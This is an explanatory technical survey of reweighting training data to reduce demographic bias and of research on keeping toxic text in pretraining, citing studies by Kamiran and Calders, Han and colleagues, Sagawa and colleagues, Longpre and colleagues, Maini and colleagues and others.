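Stranisci and Hardmeier found that filters tend to make groups that are already scarce in the data even scarcer. Reweighting deletes no data, so its advocates recommend it when there is too little data about a group to lose any. They use it mainly against label imbalance, where the number of examples differs across classes, such as occupations, or across combinations of class and social group.

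### How a majority dominates the average loss

Suppose a model learns to tell surgeons from nurses using 1,000 biographies:

| | Surgeons | Nurses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 450 | 100 | 550 |
| Women | 50 | 400 | 450 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, and the female surgeons account for only one in twenty of the terms in that average. A crude model that used only gender, calling every man a surgeon and every woman a nurse, would be right 850 times out of 1,000. That 85% accuracy looks respectable, but the model would recognise every male surgeon and no female surgeon, which is the largest possible gap in true positive rates.

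A real model also learns from the rest of each biography, but gender still helps it predict occupation because 82% of the men are surgeons and only 11% of the women are. When the other evidence is ambiguous, the model lowers its average loss by predicting in line with those rates, and most of the resulting errors are on female surgeons and male nurses.

### Formulas for the weights

The simplest correction is inverse class frequency. With N examples in K classes, and n_y examples in class y, each example gets the weight

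$$w_i = \frac{N}{K\,n_{y_i}}$$

If 20 of 1,000 comments are toxic, each toxic comment gets a weight of 25 and each harmless one gets 0.51. A classifier that calls everything harmless classifies 98% of the comments correctly, but those comments carry only half of the total weight, so it no longer scores well.

These weights also change what the classifier's scores mean. They multiply the odds it gives for toxicity by the ratio of the two weights, here 49, so a comment with a real 2% chance of being toxic scores 50%. Hartmann and colleagues described the same distortion in Perspective's scores.

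In the surgeon example, weighting by inverse class frequency changes nothing, because there are 500 surgeons and 500 nurses and every weight is 1. Balancing men against women helps only slightly, because it gives women a weight of 1.11, so the 50 female surgeons count as 56. The imbalance is in the combination of gender and occupation, so the weights have to depend on both.

The standard method for this comes from Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*. They had in mind records such as an employment bureau's, where past employers favoured one group and a model trained on the records would do the same. In their small example, four of five male applicants got the job and two of five female applicants did. For an example with group g and label y, their weight is

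$$w(g,y) = \frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)} = \frac{P(y)}{P(y\mid g)}$$

The numerator is the share of the data the combination would have if group and label were independent, and the denominator is its actual share. For female surgeons, the weight is 0.45 × 0.5 / 0.05 = 4.5.

Joint balance goes further and makes every combination count equally. Its weight is proportional to 1/P(g,y). With the weights scaled to average 1, |G| groups and |Y| classes, it is

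$$w(g,y) = \frac{N}{|G|\,|Y|\,n_{g,y}}$$

The table shows both methods applied to the 1,000 biographies, along with down-sampling, which randomly deletes examples until every combination is the same size as the smallest.

| | Count | Kamiran–Calders weight | Weighted count | Joint-balance weight | Weighted count | Kept by down-sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male surgeons | 450 | 0.61 | 275 | 0.56 | 250 | 50 |
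| Female surgeons | 50 | 4.5 | 225 | 5 | 250 | 50 |
| Male nurses | 100 | 2.75 | 275 | 2.5 | 250 | 50 |
| Female nurses | 400 | 0.56 | 225 | 0.63 | 250 | 50 |

With any of these methods, surgeons make up half of the men's total weight and half of the women's. Gender alone then no longer predicts occupation, and the crude model's weighted accuracy drops from 85% to 50%. Kamiran and Calders's weights leave the totals for each gender and each occupation unchanged, while joint balance equalises those too. This hardly matters in this example, but it matters a lot with dozens of occupations, because the rarest occupation then counts as much as the most common one.

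### Why not just discard the surplus?

Down-sampling reaches the same balance with no weights at all, but it throws away 800 of the 1,000 biographies. Among them are 400 male surgeons, whose biographies contain plenty of information about how people describe surgery. Survey statisticians have a rough measure of what a weighted sample is worth, the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

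It comes to about 461 for joint balance and 485 for Kamiran and Calders's weights, compared with 200 for down-sampling. Weighting therefore also wastes some of the data, but much less than down-sampling does. Unlike counterfactual augmentation, weighting adds no artificial text.

Reweighting can't add variety. If the biographies of fifty women are weighted to count as 250, they still describe only fifty careers, and any mislabelled biography among them does five times as much damage.

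Kamiran and Calders got their best results from changing some of the labels and from resampling that duplicates or drops borderline cases first, rather than from weighting. But weighting has the advantage of leaving the records unchanged. They also found that the most obvious alternative, deleting the gender or ethnicity column, did not always remove the discrimination. De-Arteaga and colleagues ran into the same problem when they deleted names and pronouns from biographies.

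### A test on biographies and tweets

Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) tested weighting on text in *Balancing out Bias*, whereas Kamiran and Calders had worked with tables of records. Their first dataset was the biographies from *Bias in Bios*, with about 257,000 training examples across 28 occupations. They trained a small network to predict the occupation from BERT's output for each biography. They left BERT unchanged, so the weights could affect only the small network.

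They compared three kinds of balance: equal totals for men and women, joint balance, and equal totals for men and women within each occupation. The last is their own proposal, and its weight is

$$w(g,y) = \frac{n_y}{|G|\,n_{g,y}}$$

It keeps common occupations more common than rare ones. In the surgeon example it gives the same weights as joint balance, because the two occupations are the same size. The gap in the next table is a kind of average, across occupations, of the difference between men's and women's true positive rates.

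| Method | Biographies used | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 257,000 | 82.3% | 16.0 |
| Weights, gender only | 257,000 | 82.3% | 15.6 |
| Weights, joint balance | 257,000 | 74.7% | 7.4 |
| Weights, gender within occupation | 257,000 | 75.7% | 13.9 |
| Down-sampling, joint balance | 5,000 | 66.1% | 10.9 |
| Down-sampling, gender within occupation | 37,000 | 79.4% | 9.7 |

Balancing gender alone had almost no effect, as the arithmetic above suggests. Joint balance with weights more than halved the gap but lowered accuracy by 7.6 points, partly because it makes rare occupations count as much as common ones, which still dominate the test data.

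The joint-balance rows are good evidence for keeping scarce data. Down-sampling had to cut all 56 combinations of gender and occupation to the size of the smallest. That left 5,000 biographies, and down-sampling did worse than weighting on both measures. But when the data was balanced within occupations, down-sampling kept 37,000 biographies and beat weighting on both measures. Han and colleagues judged it the best compromise of all, so their headline result on biographies came from discarding data. They don't explain why weighting did so badly in that case, and the weighted and down-sampled versions also differed in training settings such as the learning rate.

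Their second dataset was 100,000 tweets. The task was to predict whether a tweet had come with a happy or a sad emoji, and the groups were tweets in African American English and in Standard American English. The training set was deliberately skewed. Happy tweets in African American English made up 40% of it, sad tweets in Standard American English made up another 40%, and the other two combinations made up 10% each. Joint-balance weights cut the gap from 31.0 to 21.5 and raised accuracy from 71.6% to 74.0%. Down-sampling did slightly worse on both, with a gap of 23.2 and an accuracy of 71.9%.

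Weighting was also fast. The best alternative trained the network against adversaries, which were themselves trained to detect the dialect from the network's internal representations. It reached a gap of 18.5 but took 109 times as long as ordinary training, or about an hour instead of 35 seconds.

A gap of 21.5 is still large for data that the weights had balanced perfectly. In a preliminary experiment, Han and colleagues deliberately weighted the data slightly against the original skew. The gap fell to 11.3, and accuracy was 74.5%. Balancing the weighted counts evidently does not ensure that the trained model treats groups equally, so a developer may have to tune the weights against a measured gap instead of relying on a formula.

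They also tried giving the classifier each writer's dialect as an input, with a separate component for each group. Without balancing, this raised the gap to 65.2, because the classifier could use the skew directly. With joint-balance weights, the same design had a gap of 13.8 and an accuracy of 74.9%. However, it needs to know the writer's group for every prediction.

### Detecting bias against nine kinds of group

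The more recent *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests classifiers that could screen training data for bias. Its benchmark combines twelve English datasets and contains 46,781 texts. A classifier has to decide which of nine characteristics a text targets, if any: gender identity, sexual orientation, disability, age, race, nationality, religion, socioeconomic status or physical appearance. About 70% of the texts are biased, and about 12% of those target more than one characteristic. Gender and race are common targets, while physical appearance is rare.

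The team fine-tuned six models with and without weights. For text i and characteristic m, the weighted loss is

$$\ell_{i,m} = \begin{cases} -\,w_i\,\alpha_m \ln p_{i,m} & \text{if the text targets the characteristic} \\ -\,w_i \ln(1-p_{i,m}) & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

Here p is the model's probability that the text targets the characteristic. Training minimises the average of these losses over all texts and all nine characteristics. α_m adjusts for the differing frequencies of the characteristics, and w_i adjusts for the unequal numbers of biased and unbiased texts.

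In the table, a false alarm is an unbiased text that the model flags, and a miss is a biased text that it passes. The last column gives the difference in miss rate, in percentage points, between the characteristic the model detects worst and the one it detects best. Each cell shows the figure without weights first, then with weights.

| Model | False alarms | Misses | Largest gap in miss rates |
|---|---|---|---|
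| RoBERTa-base | 29.9% → 32.8% | 8.2% → 5.0% | 49.0 → 18.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 22.1% → 32.5% | 9.7% → 3.3% | 30.7 → 19.2 |
| DeBERTa-v2-XL | 20.3% → 22.5% | 7.5% → 4.7% | 31.2 → 20.8 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 22.3% → 25.3% | 8.3% → 4.4% | 46.5 → 25.8 |
| GPT-2-large | 29.5% → 55.0% | 11.0% → 2.9% | 48.3 → 27.1 |
| GPT-2-XL | 25.3% → 42.6% | 10.8% → 3.8% | 36.7 → 30.0 |

Weighting reduced misses in every model and made detection more even across the nine characteristics. It also raised the false alarm rate in every model, nearly doubling it for GPT-2-large. This increase is consistent with how weighting shifts the predicted odds. Each characteristic is absent from most texts, so a weight that favours its presence raises its score on every text, and a text is flagged if any one of the nine scores is high enough.

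The models usually got slightly better overall at naming the right targets. The exception was DeBERTa-v3-large, whose average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 81.7 to 77.6. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that weighting may make training unstable in some cases. They trained the weighted models for six passes through the data and the others for four, so some of the difference may come from the extra training.

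Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common biased text is in the data the classifier will run on. Out of 1,000 texts like those in the benchmark, RoBERTa-large would miss about 68 biased ones without weights and 23 with them, while its false alarms would rise from 66 to 98, so weighting reduces total errors. If only 1% of a web corpus is biased and the error rates stay the same, the weights would prevent less than one miss per 1,000 documents on average and add about 100 false alarms. The real increase in false alarms would probably be smaller, because the benchmark's unbiased texts often mention social groups, which makes them harder to classify than ordinary web pages. A filter trained with weights would still discard more harmless text, much of it about the groups the filter was meant to protect.

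### Who bears the cost

Kamiran and Calders's weights, which can be written as P(y)/P(y|g), have a subtler side effect. If a group has an above-average rate of some outcome, each of its positive examples gets a weight below 1, so a model trained with those weights will tend to miss more real cases in that group.

Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) used simulations to study how much this matters in *Reweighting is not Harmless*. They generated tables of artificial patients, not text, in which they knew every true outcome. In one condition, a minority made up 20% of the patients, and 13.5% of its members had the illness, compared with 10% of the majority. The overall rate was then 10.7%, so sick patients got a weight of about 0.79 in the minority and about 1.07 in the majority. With groups of equal size, the weights would have been about 0.87 and 1.18. A small group's weights are further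 from 1 because the overall rate mostly reflects the majority.

Weighting brought the two groups' miss rates closer together, but about three-quarters of that narrowing came from missing more sick patients in the minority group. That group's miss rate rose by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members. Overall accuracy barely changed, so to a developer who checked only accuracy and the gap in miss rates, fairness would have seemed to improve without a downside. The pattern appeared in all six types of classifier tested, from logistic regression to neural networks.

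This objection is serious where the recorded differences between groups are real, but much weaker where the records reflect discrimination. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression. If women from a minority have it more often and doctors record it accurately, the weights will hide cases. If doctors screen those women less often, their recorded rate will be too low, and the formula will partly correct the error. The formula works the same way in both situations, so somebody has to know how the labels came about. Kamiran and Calders set out to correct data like hiring records that reflect employers' prejudice, which are closer to the second case.

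### Networks that fit every example

Another objection is that weights may stop working in large neural networks. Weights matter when a model can't classify every training example correctly, because they determine which mistakes add most to the loss. A network large enough to classify every example correctly doesn't have to trade one mistake against another.

The mathematics for a two-class model is short. Let m be the distance by which the model classifies an example correctly, and let s be the overall scale of its parameters. Once the example is well on the right side, its weighted loss is approximately

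$$w\,e^{-sm} = e^{-(sm-\ln w)}$$

Training can keep lowering this loss by increasing s. Even a weight of 256 subtracts only ln 256, or about 5.5, from the exponent, and that constant matters less as s grows. In the limit, the boundary between the classes depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights. Earlier theorists had proved this for simple linear networks.

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 photographs of each, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one animal to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network classified as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data no clear relationship between the two remained. Networks trained with different weights agreed with each other on 82% of test images,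 about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point (78%), although the 82% figure pools nine runs for each weight, which makes it somewhat more stable.

When the training set had more images of one animal, weighting the loss failed to correct the imbalance, but removing images did change the predictions. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later formally explained why the effect of weights fades as training proceeds.

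Even when the loss is reweighted, large models can have high error rates on some groups. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained image models to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men were rare in the data, so a model could use gender as a shortcut. The researchers used joint-balance weights and measured error on the combination of hair colour and gender with the highest error. This worst-group error was 25.6% in the smallest model and exceeded 60% in models wide enough to fit every training image, even though the wider models had lower average error.

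Sagawa and colleagues explain this by how much a model has to memorise. If the description of someone's work is misleading in one in five of the 1,000 biographies, a large model that relies on the work has to memorise about 200 exceptions to get everything right. One that relies on gender has to memorise only 150, the 50 female surgeons and 100 male nurses. If training favours the solution with less memorisation, the model will use gender. Weights don't change these numbers, but down-sampling to the balanced set of 200 biographies does, leaving about 40 exceptions for a model that relies on the work and 100 for one that relies on gender.

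The team proved a version of this for a simple linear model. When the minority is extremely small and the shortcut is reliable enough, a sufficiently large model gets at least two-thirds of the worst group wrong, while a small weighted one can get less than a quarter wrong. In simulations, making the model larger did no harm when the groups were the same size.

They then trained a large model on a balanced sample of 3.4% of the celebrity photographs. Its worst-group error was 15.1%, much lower than the best weighted model's 25.6%, and its average error was about the same. This is the best evidence against the advocates' main argument, because discarding nearly all of the data worked better in that setting than weighting all of it.

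Supporters of weighting can reasonably reply that, for many language models, developers usually stop training long before the effect of the weights fades. Byrd and Lipton's own results support this. When they fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases with the most extreme weights, the proportion of pairs it labelled as paraphrases took more than 100 passes through the data to settle. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes. Majumdar and colleagues' models still showed clear effects of weighting after six. Han and colleagues trained a small network on top of a frozen model, and it did not come close to fitting every biography.

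L2 regularisation also helps. It penalises large parameters, which limits how far s can grow, and Byrd and Lipton found that it restored some of the weights' effect. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not, presumably because it doesn't limit the size of the parameters. Sagawa and colleagues found that stronger L2 regularisation lowered worst-group error in large weighted models but raised average error somewhat.

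*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that how well these remedies work depends on settings other than the weights. The effect of a weight of 5, for example, also depends on the strength of the penalty and on when training stops. The developer therefore has to measure the gap between groups on separate data to find out what the weights did.

### Balancing the words is not enough

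Even when weights take effect, they balance only the features somebody listed. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tested what happens to the others. They use "bias" to mean a correlation between a word and a label, not the unequal treatment of social groups, but the mechanism is relevant to both.

One dataset that Serrano and colleagues used, SNLI, contains pairs of sentences that a model must label according to whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Of the training pairs that contain the word "nobody", 2,368 are labelled "contradiction" and only 13 have another label, though the word should not determine the label by itself. The researchers looked for a weight for every training pair that would make each common word equally associated with every label, which for SNLI meant balancing 3,866 words at once. No simple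 formula can do that, so they used an optimisation procedure to get as close as possible. It reduced the average imbalance in three datasets and increased it in a fourth, which they dropped.

They then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with and without the weights. To detect leftover bias, they took the words most strongly tied to each label and compared the model's accuracy on test examples where those words appeared with their usual label and on examples where they appeared with an unusual one. They calculated how likely such a difference would be if the errors fell at random. For SNLI, the probability was at most about 10⁻²³ without weights and still at most about 10⁻¹⁴ with them. For a set of possibly duplicate Quora questions, it was at most about 10⁻¹⁷ without weights and at most about 10⁻⁵ with them. Smaller models that they trained from scratch were biased too, so pretraining can't be the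 only cause.

Serrano and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the examples with unusual labels are few and similar to one another, so a model learns less from them however heavily they are weighted. Second, balancing single words made word pairs less balanced, and a large model can pick up the old association from those pairs. In a sample of 200 two-word sequences from SNLI, the average imbalance rose from 0.059 to 0.122, and it also rose in the other two datasets. The researchers conclude that changing the data alone may not be enough to remove bias from language models.

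That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence. The test measures how certain it is that some bias remains, not how large the bias is, so with a large test set even a small bias produces a tiny probability. On average, the weights weakened the evidence of bias in every fine-tuned model, and on the third dataset, QNLI, the weighted models showed no clear bias. Balancing thousands of overlapping words is also much harder than balancing two genders across 28 occupations. Still, the experiment identifies a real danger for social bias, because a developer can balance "he" and "she" perfectly yet leave, or even strengthen, an association between a label and phrases such as "maternity leave".

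### When nobody knows the group

Every formula that corrects for group and label requires the group of each training example, which most datasets don't record, so researchers have to infer it. In Han and colleagues' experiment, each tweet's "race" label is derived from its language, so it is at best a label for dialect. The biographies are labeled with only two genders.

The problem grows with the number of traits. Han and colleagues point out that k traits with two values each produce 2^k groups. Five such traits and 28 occupations would give 896 combinations. Many of these might contain no examples, and reweighting has no effect on an empty combination.

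Some newer methods set weights without group labels. *LiLAW* (2025) describes one that learns the weights during training from each example's difficulty. It also ignores how common each class is. Even so, when its developers compared outcomes by sex, race and age, most gaps between disadvantaged groups and the reference group shrank. A plausible reason is that examples from neglected groups are harder for a model. But mislabelled examples are hard too, and a method without group labels can't guarantee an improvement for any particular group. Developers would still need group labels for a test set to check whether it had worked, though a test set can be far smaller than a training set.

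### Why text generators are harder to reweight

All of these experiments concern classifiers. Each of a classifier's training examples has a label, so a developer can make a small table of weights, one for each combination of group and label. Pretraining documents have no such label, and the model predicts the next token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. One document may also mention many groups or none.

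A developer could still build a table for a single association, as in the earlier example that gave "he" a weight of 9 after "the nurse said that". But every stereotype would need its own table. A sentence about an elderly Muslim nurse would fall under the tables for age, religion and occupation, and each might give it a different weight. Serrano and colleagues had the same difficulty with overlapping words, even though they worked with short, labelled sentences, which made the task much easier.

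Developers can more easily weight whole documents or sources. They often do this by sampling some sources more frequently than others, which has the same average effect as a larger weight. Weighting can increase a group's share of the data. African American English makes up about 0.07% of C4's documents, and a weight of 10 would raise its share to about 0.7%. Weighting can also replace a filter's sharp threshold with a gradual penalty. If a document's weight is 1 minus its toxicity score, a page that scores 0.3 keeps a weight of 0.7, whereas a strict filter would delete it. Weights can also compensate for a filter's side effects, and OpenAI used them this way for the image generator DALL·E 2.

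But a document's weight applies to everything in it. A profile of a female surgeon may also call the nurses around her "the girls", and a higher weight reinforces both portrayals. Changing the mix of sources also doesn't change the associations within each source. Favouring Wikipedia and books over web comments should reduce insults, yet BERT and ALBERT, which were trained only on Wikipedia and books, still tended to score the stereotyped sentences in CrowS-Pairs as more likely than the alternatives. And a weight of 10 on a small collection of dialect text makes a few writers represent everyone who uses that dialect, and makes the model more likely to memorise what they wrote.

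Class and group weights fit more naturally one step earlier, in the classifiers that decide what to filter. If most comments containing the word "gay" in a toxicity classifier's training set are abusive, the classifier will learn to treat the word as a sign of abuse. Kamiran and Calders's formula applies directly, with "mentions gay people" as the group and "toxic" as the label. The weights would make group and label independent in the training data, so the word alone would no longer raise the score.

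## The case for keeping toxic data and correcting the model later

Some researchers would keep toxic text in the training data and correct the model afterwards, for two reasons. A model trained on little abusive text may fail to recognise abuse, which matters if it has to moderate comments or detect that a user is baiting it. A trait may also be easier to suppress when the model represents it clearly, because developers can then change it without affecting much else. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good, but the second depends mostly on one experiment with small models.

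### Does filtering make models worse at recognising abuse?

In the largest test, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the age, sources and filtering of the data. To filter for toxicity, they scored documents with Perspective and removed those above a threshold of 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents, those scoring below 0.06.

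They measured toxic generation much as Gehman and colleagues had, with 25 continuations per prompt. For recognition, they fine-tuned each model on four datasets of offensive or hateful text and computed the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random toxic text above a random harmless one. The AUC is given as a percentage, so 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. They also tested the models on about 30 question-answering datasets, most of them unrelated to toxicity. The table gives the results for C4. The recognition column averages the four datasets, and the last column shows the change relative to no filter.

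| Documents removed | Data kept | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Recognition (AUC) | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.06 | 92% | 0.50 | 0.88 | 90.1 | +1.7% |
| None | 100% | 0.42 | 0.85 | 88.9 | 0 |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | 0.42 | 0.84 | 88.3 | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | 0.40 | 0.81 | 88.1 | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | 0.35 | 0.71 | 87.5 | −1.2% |
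| Above 0.5 | 76% | 0.30 | 0.65 | 87.3 | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | 0.20 | 0.55 | 84.3 | −2.7% |

Longpre and colleagues removed 24% of their documents with a threshold of 0.5, although Welbl and colleagues found that only 0.6% of C4 scored above 0.5. The figures differ partly because Longpre and colleagues used a version of C4 without its usual word blocklist.

Stricter filters made the models less toxic but worse at the other two tasks. Recognition fell only slightly until the strictest filter, where most of the loss came from DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers. The AUC on DynaHate's hardest round fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while the AUC on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. When the team applied the same threshold to the Pile, a more varied corpus, average recognition fell by 2.7%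 instead of 5.2%, even though the filter removed about as much text.

Longpre and colleagues had the resources to train each model only once, so small differences may be noise. Their two sets of results for unfiltered C4 differ by 1.9 points on one of the recognition tests. They also concede that the losses in question answering may come from having less data. The inverse filter partly answers that objection, because the model did better on both tasks with 8% less data. However, pages that score near zero may be unusual in other ways. Many of them may be product listings, for example.

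Filtering for quality had a different effect. Longpre and colleagues used a classifier that favours text resembling Wikipedia and books to remove between 9% and 54% of C4. Question answering improved by 0.7% to 2.5% on average, and recognition of toxic text improved by up to 1.8%, but toxic generation rose by 7% to 11%. One reason may be that books are well written but often contain swearing and sex. Leaving books out of the Pile reduced toxic generation by 6.2% and recognition by 1.3%. Books can't be the only reason, though, because removing the highest-quality documents from C4 also made the model more toxic.

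Longpre and colleagues recommend that developers use pretraining to build up recognition and rely on later methods to curb toxic output.

### Labelling toxic text

One way to keep toxic text in the training data is to label it for the model. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, cut a corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens, scored each with Perspective and put a label in front of some of them, in one of two formats. MEDA uses a number, with "toxicity: 0.5" for samples that score 0.5 or more and "toxicity: 0.1" for those below 0.1. INST uses words, such as "This is a non-toxic post."

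About 4% of the samples were toxic, and nine in ten of those got a label. MEDA also labelled 17% of all samples as non-toxic, and INST labelled 31%. The rest were left unchanged so that the model would also learn from unlabelled text. When the model generates text, the developer puts the non-toxic label before the prompt.

For comparison, the team trained models on filtered data, replacing the toxic samples with harmless ones. Averaged over four models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, the filter cut toxicity probability by 17%, MEDA by 54% and INST by 61%. Accuracy on five standard language tasks hardly changed. With 8.3 billion parameters, the filter cut toxicity probability by 20% and INST by 70%.

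These large reductions depend on using the label at generation time. Prabhumoye and colleagues report that it adds 43 percentage points to MEDA's reduction and 54 to INST's, so without it the reductions would be only about 11% and 7%, less than the filter achieved. The models have learned to write both toxic and non-toxic text, and Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that using the toxic label would produce toxic text. This risk is small when a company controls the prompt, but larger when the model's weights are open.

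Their results also complicate the claim about recognition. They tested whether models could detect offensive text after seeing 32 examples in the prompt. Filtering with replacement improved detection by 2.5%, slightly more than either kind of label did. In a separate test, they removed the most toxic 2.5% of documents without replacing them, and detection fell by 8%. It is hard to see why such a small loss of data would matter so much, and the comparison involved only one pair of small models. Still, how developers replace the filtered documents may matter as much as which documents they remove.

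Later work uses labels that don't indicate toxicity. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) labels each document with its source. This makes output less toxic when generation starts from the web address of English Wikipedia. The same prompt also reduces toxicity in an ordinary model, but by less. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) cites an earlier experiment by Korbak and colleagues in which labels based on preference scores reduced toxicity even when the model generated text without a label. The paper describes the general effect of leaving out labels after training as still unclear.

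### Reading abuse without learning to write it

Ordinary pretraining teaches a model both to understand insults and to produce them. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that separates the two. Suppose an insult in a comment thread is followed by the reply "Please stop attacking her." The model sees the insult but isn't trained to predict it. It is still trained to predict the reply, which is easier if it understands the insult.

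They tested two versions. The masked version gives toxic tokens a weight of 0 in the loss. The other penalises the model for expecting them:

$$L = -\sum_{i\notin T}\log p(x_i) \;-\; \sum_{i\in T}\log\bigl(1-p(x_i)\bigr)$$

T is again the set of toxic tokens. This penalty is gentler than the one Coalson and colleagues used, because it almost disappears once the model gives a toxic token a very low probability, whereas theirs keeps rewarding the model for pushing that probability lower.

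Wang and colleagues redid the last 4 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 1B, an open model whose developers had filtered its data for toxicity. They replaced about 5% of those tokens with Reddit documents that had failed the original filter. To measure how well the model recognized toxicity, they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to detect toxic comments from the model's internal activations.

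The original model wrote the least toxic text but was the worst at recognising toxicity. Ordinary training on the Reddit documents improved recognition but made the output much more toxic. Both versions of the new method improved recognition more than ordinary training did, without the rise in toxic output, and the advantage remained after instruction tuning. Training on only the harmless sentences from Reddit did not improve recognition, which makes this study the best evidence that models need training on toxic text itself to recognise toxicity, not just on text from the same kind of forum.

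The model trained with the penalty predicted harmless Reddit text less well, with a perplexity of 17.9, compared with 17.2 for the model trained on only the harmless sentences and 17.1 for the masked version. Wang and colleagues applied the penalty only to text that was almost certainly toxic, because penalising doubtful cases made the model slightly worse.

These results support keeping toxic text in the corpus. They also weaken the case for training on it in the ordinary way, since the models recognised abuse better when they were not trained to write it.

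### The parts of "Safety Pretraining"

Maini and colleagues combined a filter with several ways of using harmful material. They scored web pages for safety from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters. They had Llama 3.1 rewrite pages that scored 1 to 3 to explain the context. One page offered a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota, and the new version is a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. They turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then into short essays on why such requests are wrong. Finally, they scattered a special tag through unsafe passages so that developers could avoid continuations likely to lead to that tag.

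The table shows how often attacks succeeded as they added each part.

| Pretraining data | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All the web pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Adding the rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| Adding the refusals | 25.1% |
| Adding the moral essays | 20.0% |
| Adding the tags | about 8% |

The team took these measurements after safety training and a further round of fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. Safety training alone had brought the attack success rate close to zero for every model. The unrelated mathematics training then nearly quadrupled the rate for the ordinary model but barely changed it for the model with all the components. Timing also mattered for the tags. When the team introduced them only in fine-tuning, about 30% of attacks succeeded.

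Removal alone therefore made the model easier to attack. Maini and colleagues think the model had never learned how to respond to unsafe material. But the safe pages were also a smaller and narrower set, which might explain the result, and the team did not train a model on an equally small random sample. The refusals closely resemble what the test rewards, and because each row builds on the one before, adding the parts in a different order might have changed how much each seemed to contribute. The attacks asked for help with acts such as hacking and fraud, so the results are weak evidence about insults and no evidence about stereotypes.

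Even so, most of the improvement came from material about harm. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which studies how text about AI systems affects their behaviour, interprets the work of Maini and colleagues as a challenge to standard filtering. For text about AI systems, it suggests adding more examples of good behaviour, giving discussions of bad behaviour new context, and filtering out only the most harmful material.

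### Why a clear concept might be easier to suppress

The second, stronger claim implies that toxic pretraining data can make the finished model less toxic. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues for it, starting from how networks store concepts.

Much research suggests that a model represents many concepts as directions in the space of its activations. A developer can then steer the model by pushing its activations along one of those directions. But a model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues call this entanglement and measure it for concept i as

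$$E_i = \max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

where each v is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means that it lies along the same line as another. If a developer pushes the activations by a distance α against toxicity, the reading for the most entangled concept shifts by α times E. With an entanglement of 0.9, almost the whole push also lands on some other concept. With 0.3, less than a third of it does.

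For N directions in M dimensions, the largest entanglement can't be lower than

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}$$

For example, the best value three directions in a plane can reach is 0.5, when the lines are 60 degrees apart. The limit does not determine which concepts get the best positions. Li and colleagues suspected that a model gives rare concepts worse ones.

They tested this with a tiny four-dimensional network that had to represent 12 patterns, which set a lower limit of 0.43 on entanglement. The patterns came from three artificial sources. They varied how much data one source supplied and trained the network ten times on each mixture. That source's patterns were highly entangled when it supplied little data, but their entanglement dropped sharply as it supplied more, approaching the average for the other patterns, about 0.8. If toxicity behaves the same way, training on a filtered corpus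 would leave toxicity entangled with unrelated concepts, and steering the model away from it would do more damage.

### Adding 4chan to the training data

Li and colleagues then trained versions of Olmo-1B on C4 plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant and varied the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in 5-point steps, so the total ranged from 20 to 26 billion tokens. They trained two models for each mixture.

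General ability barely changed. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, was 31.2% without 4chan data, 32.8% with a 20% share and 31.4% with a 25% share. Guessing would yield 25% on average, so these scores had little room to fall even if the 4chan data had done damage.

To look for a clearer concept of toxicity, the researchers trained probes on each of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. With 25% 4chan data, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). This gain is small, but more heads had especially accurate probes, and steering uses only the best heads.

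Li and colleagues also listed the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. By their count, 6 were toxic in the model trained on C4 alone and 11 in the model trained on C4 and 4chan. The 4chan model's list includes "stupid" and "worst", but also "Jew" and "Jews", and the C4 model's list includes "Gay". Steering against such a direction might make a model avoid mentioning those groups. They measured only toxicity and loss, which would not show whether this happened.

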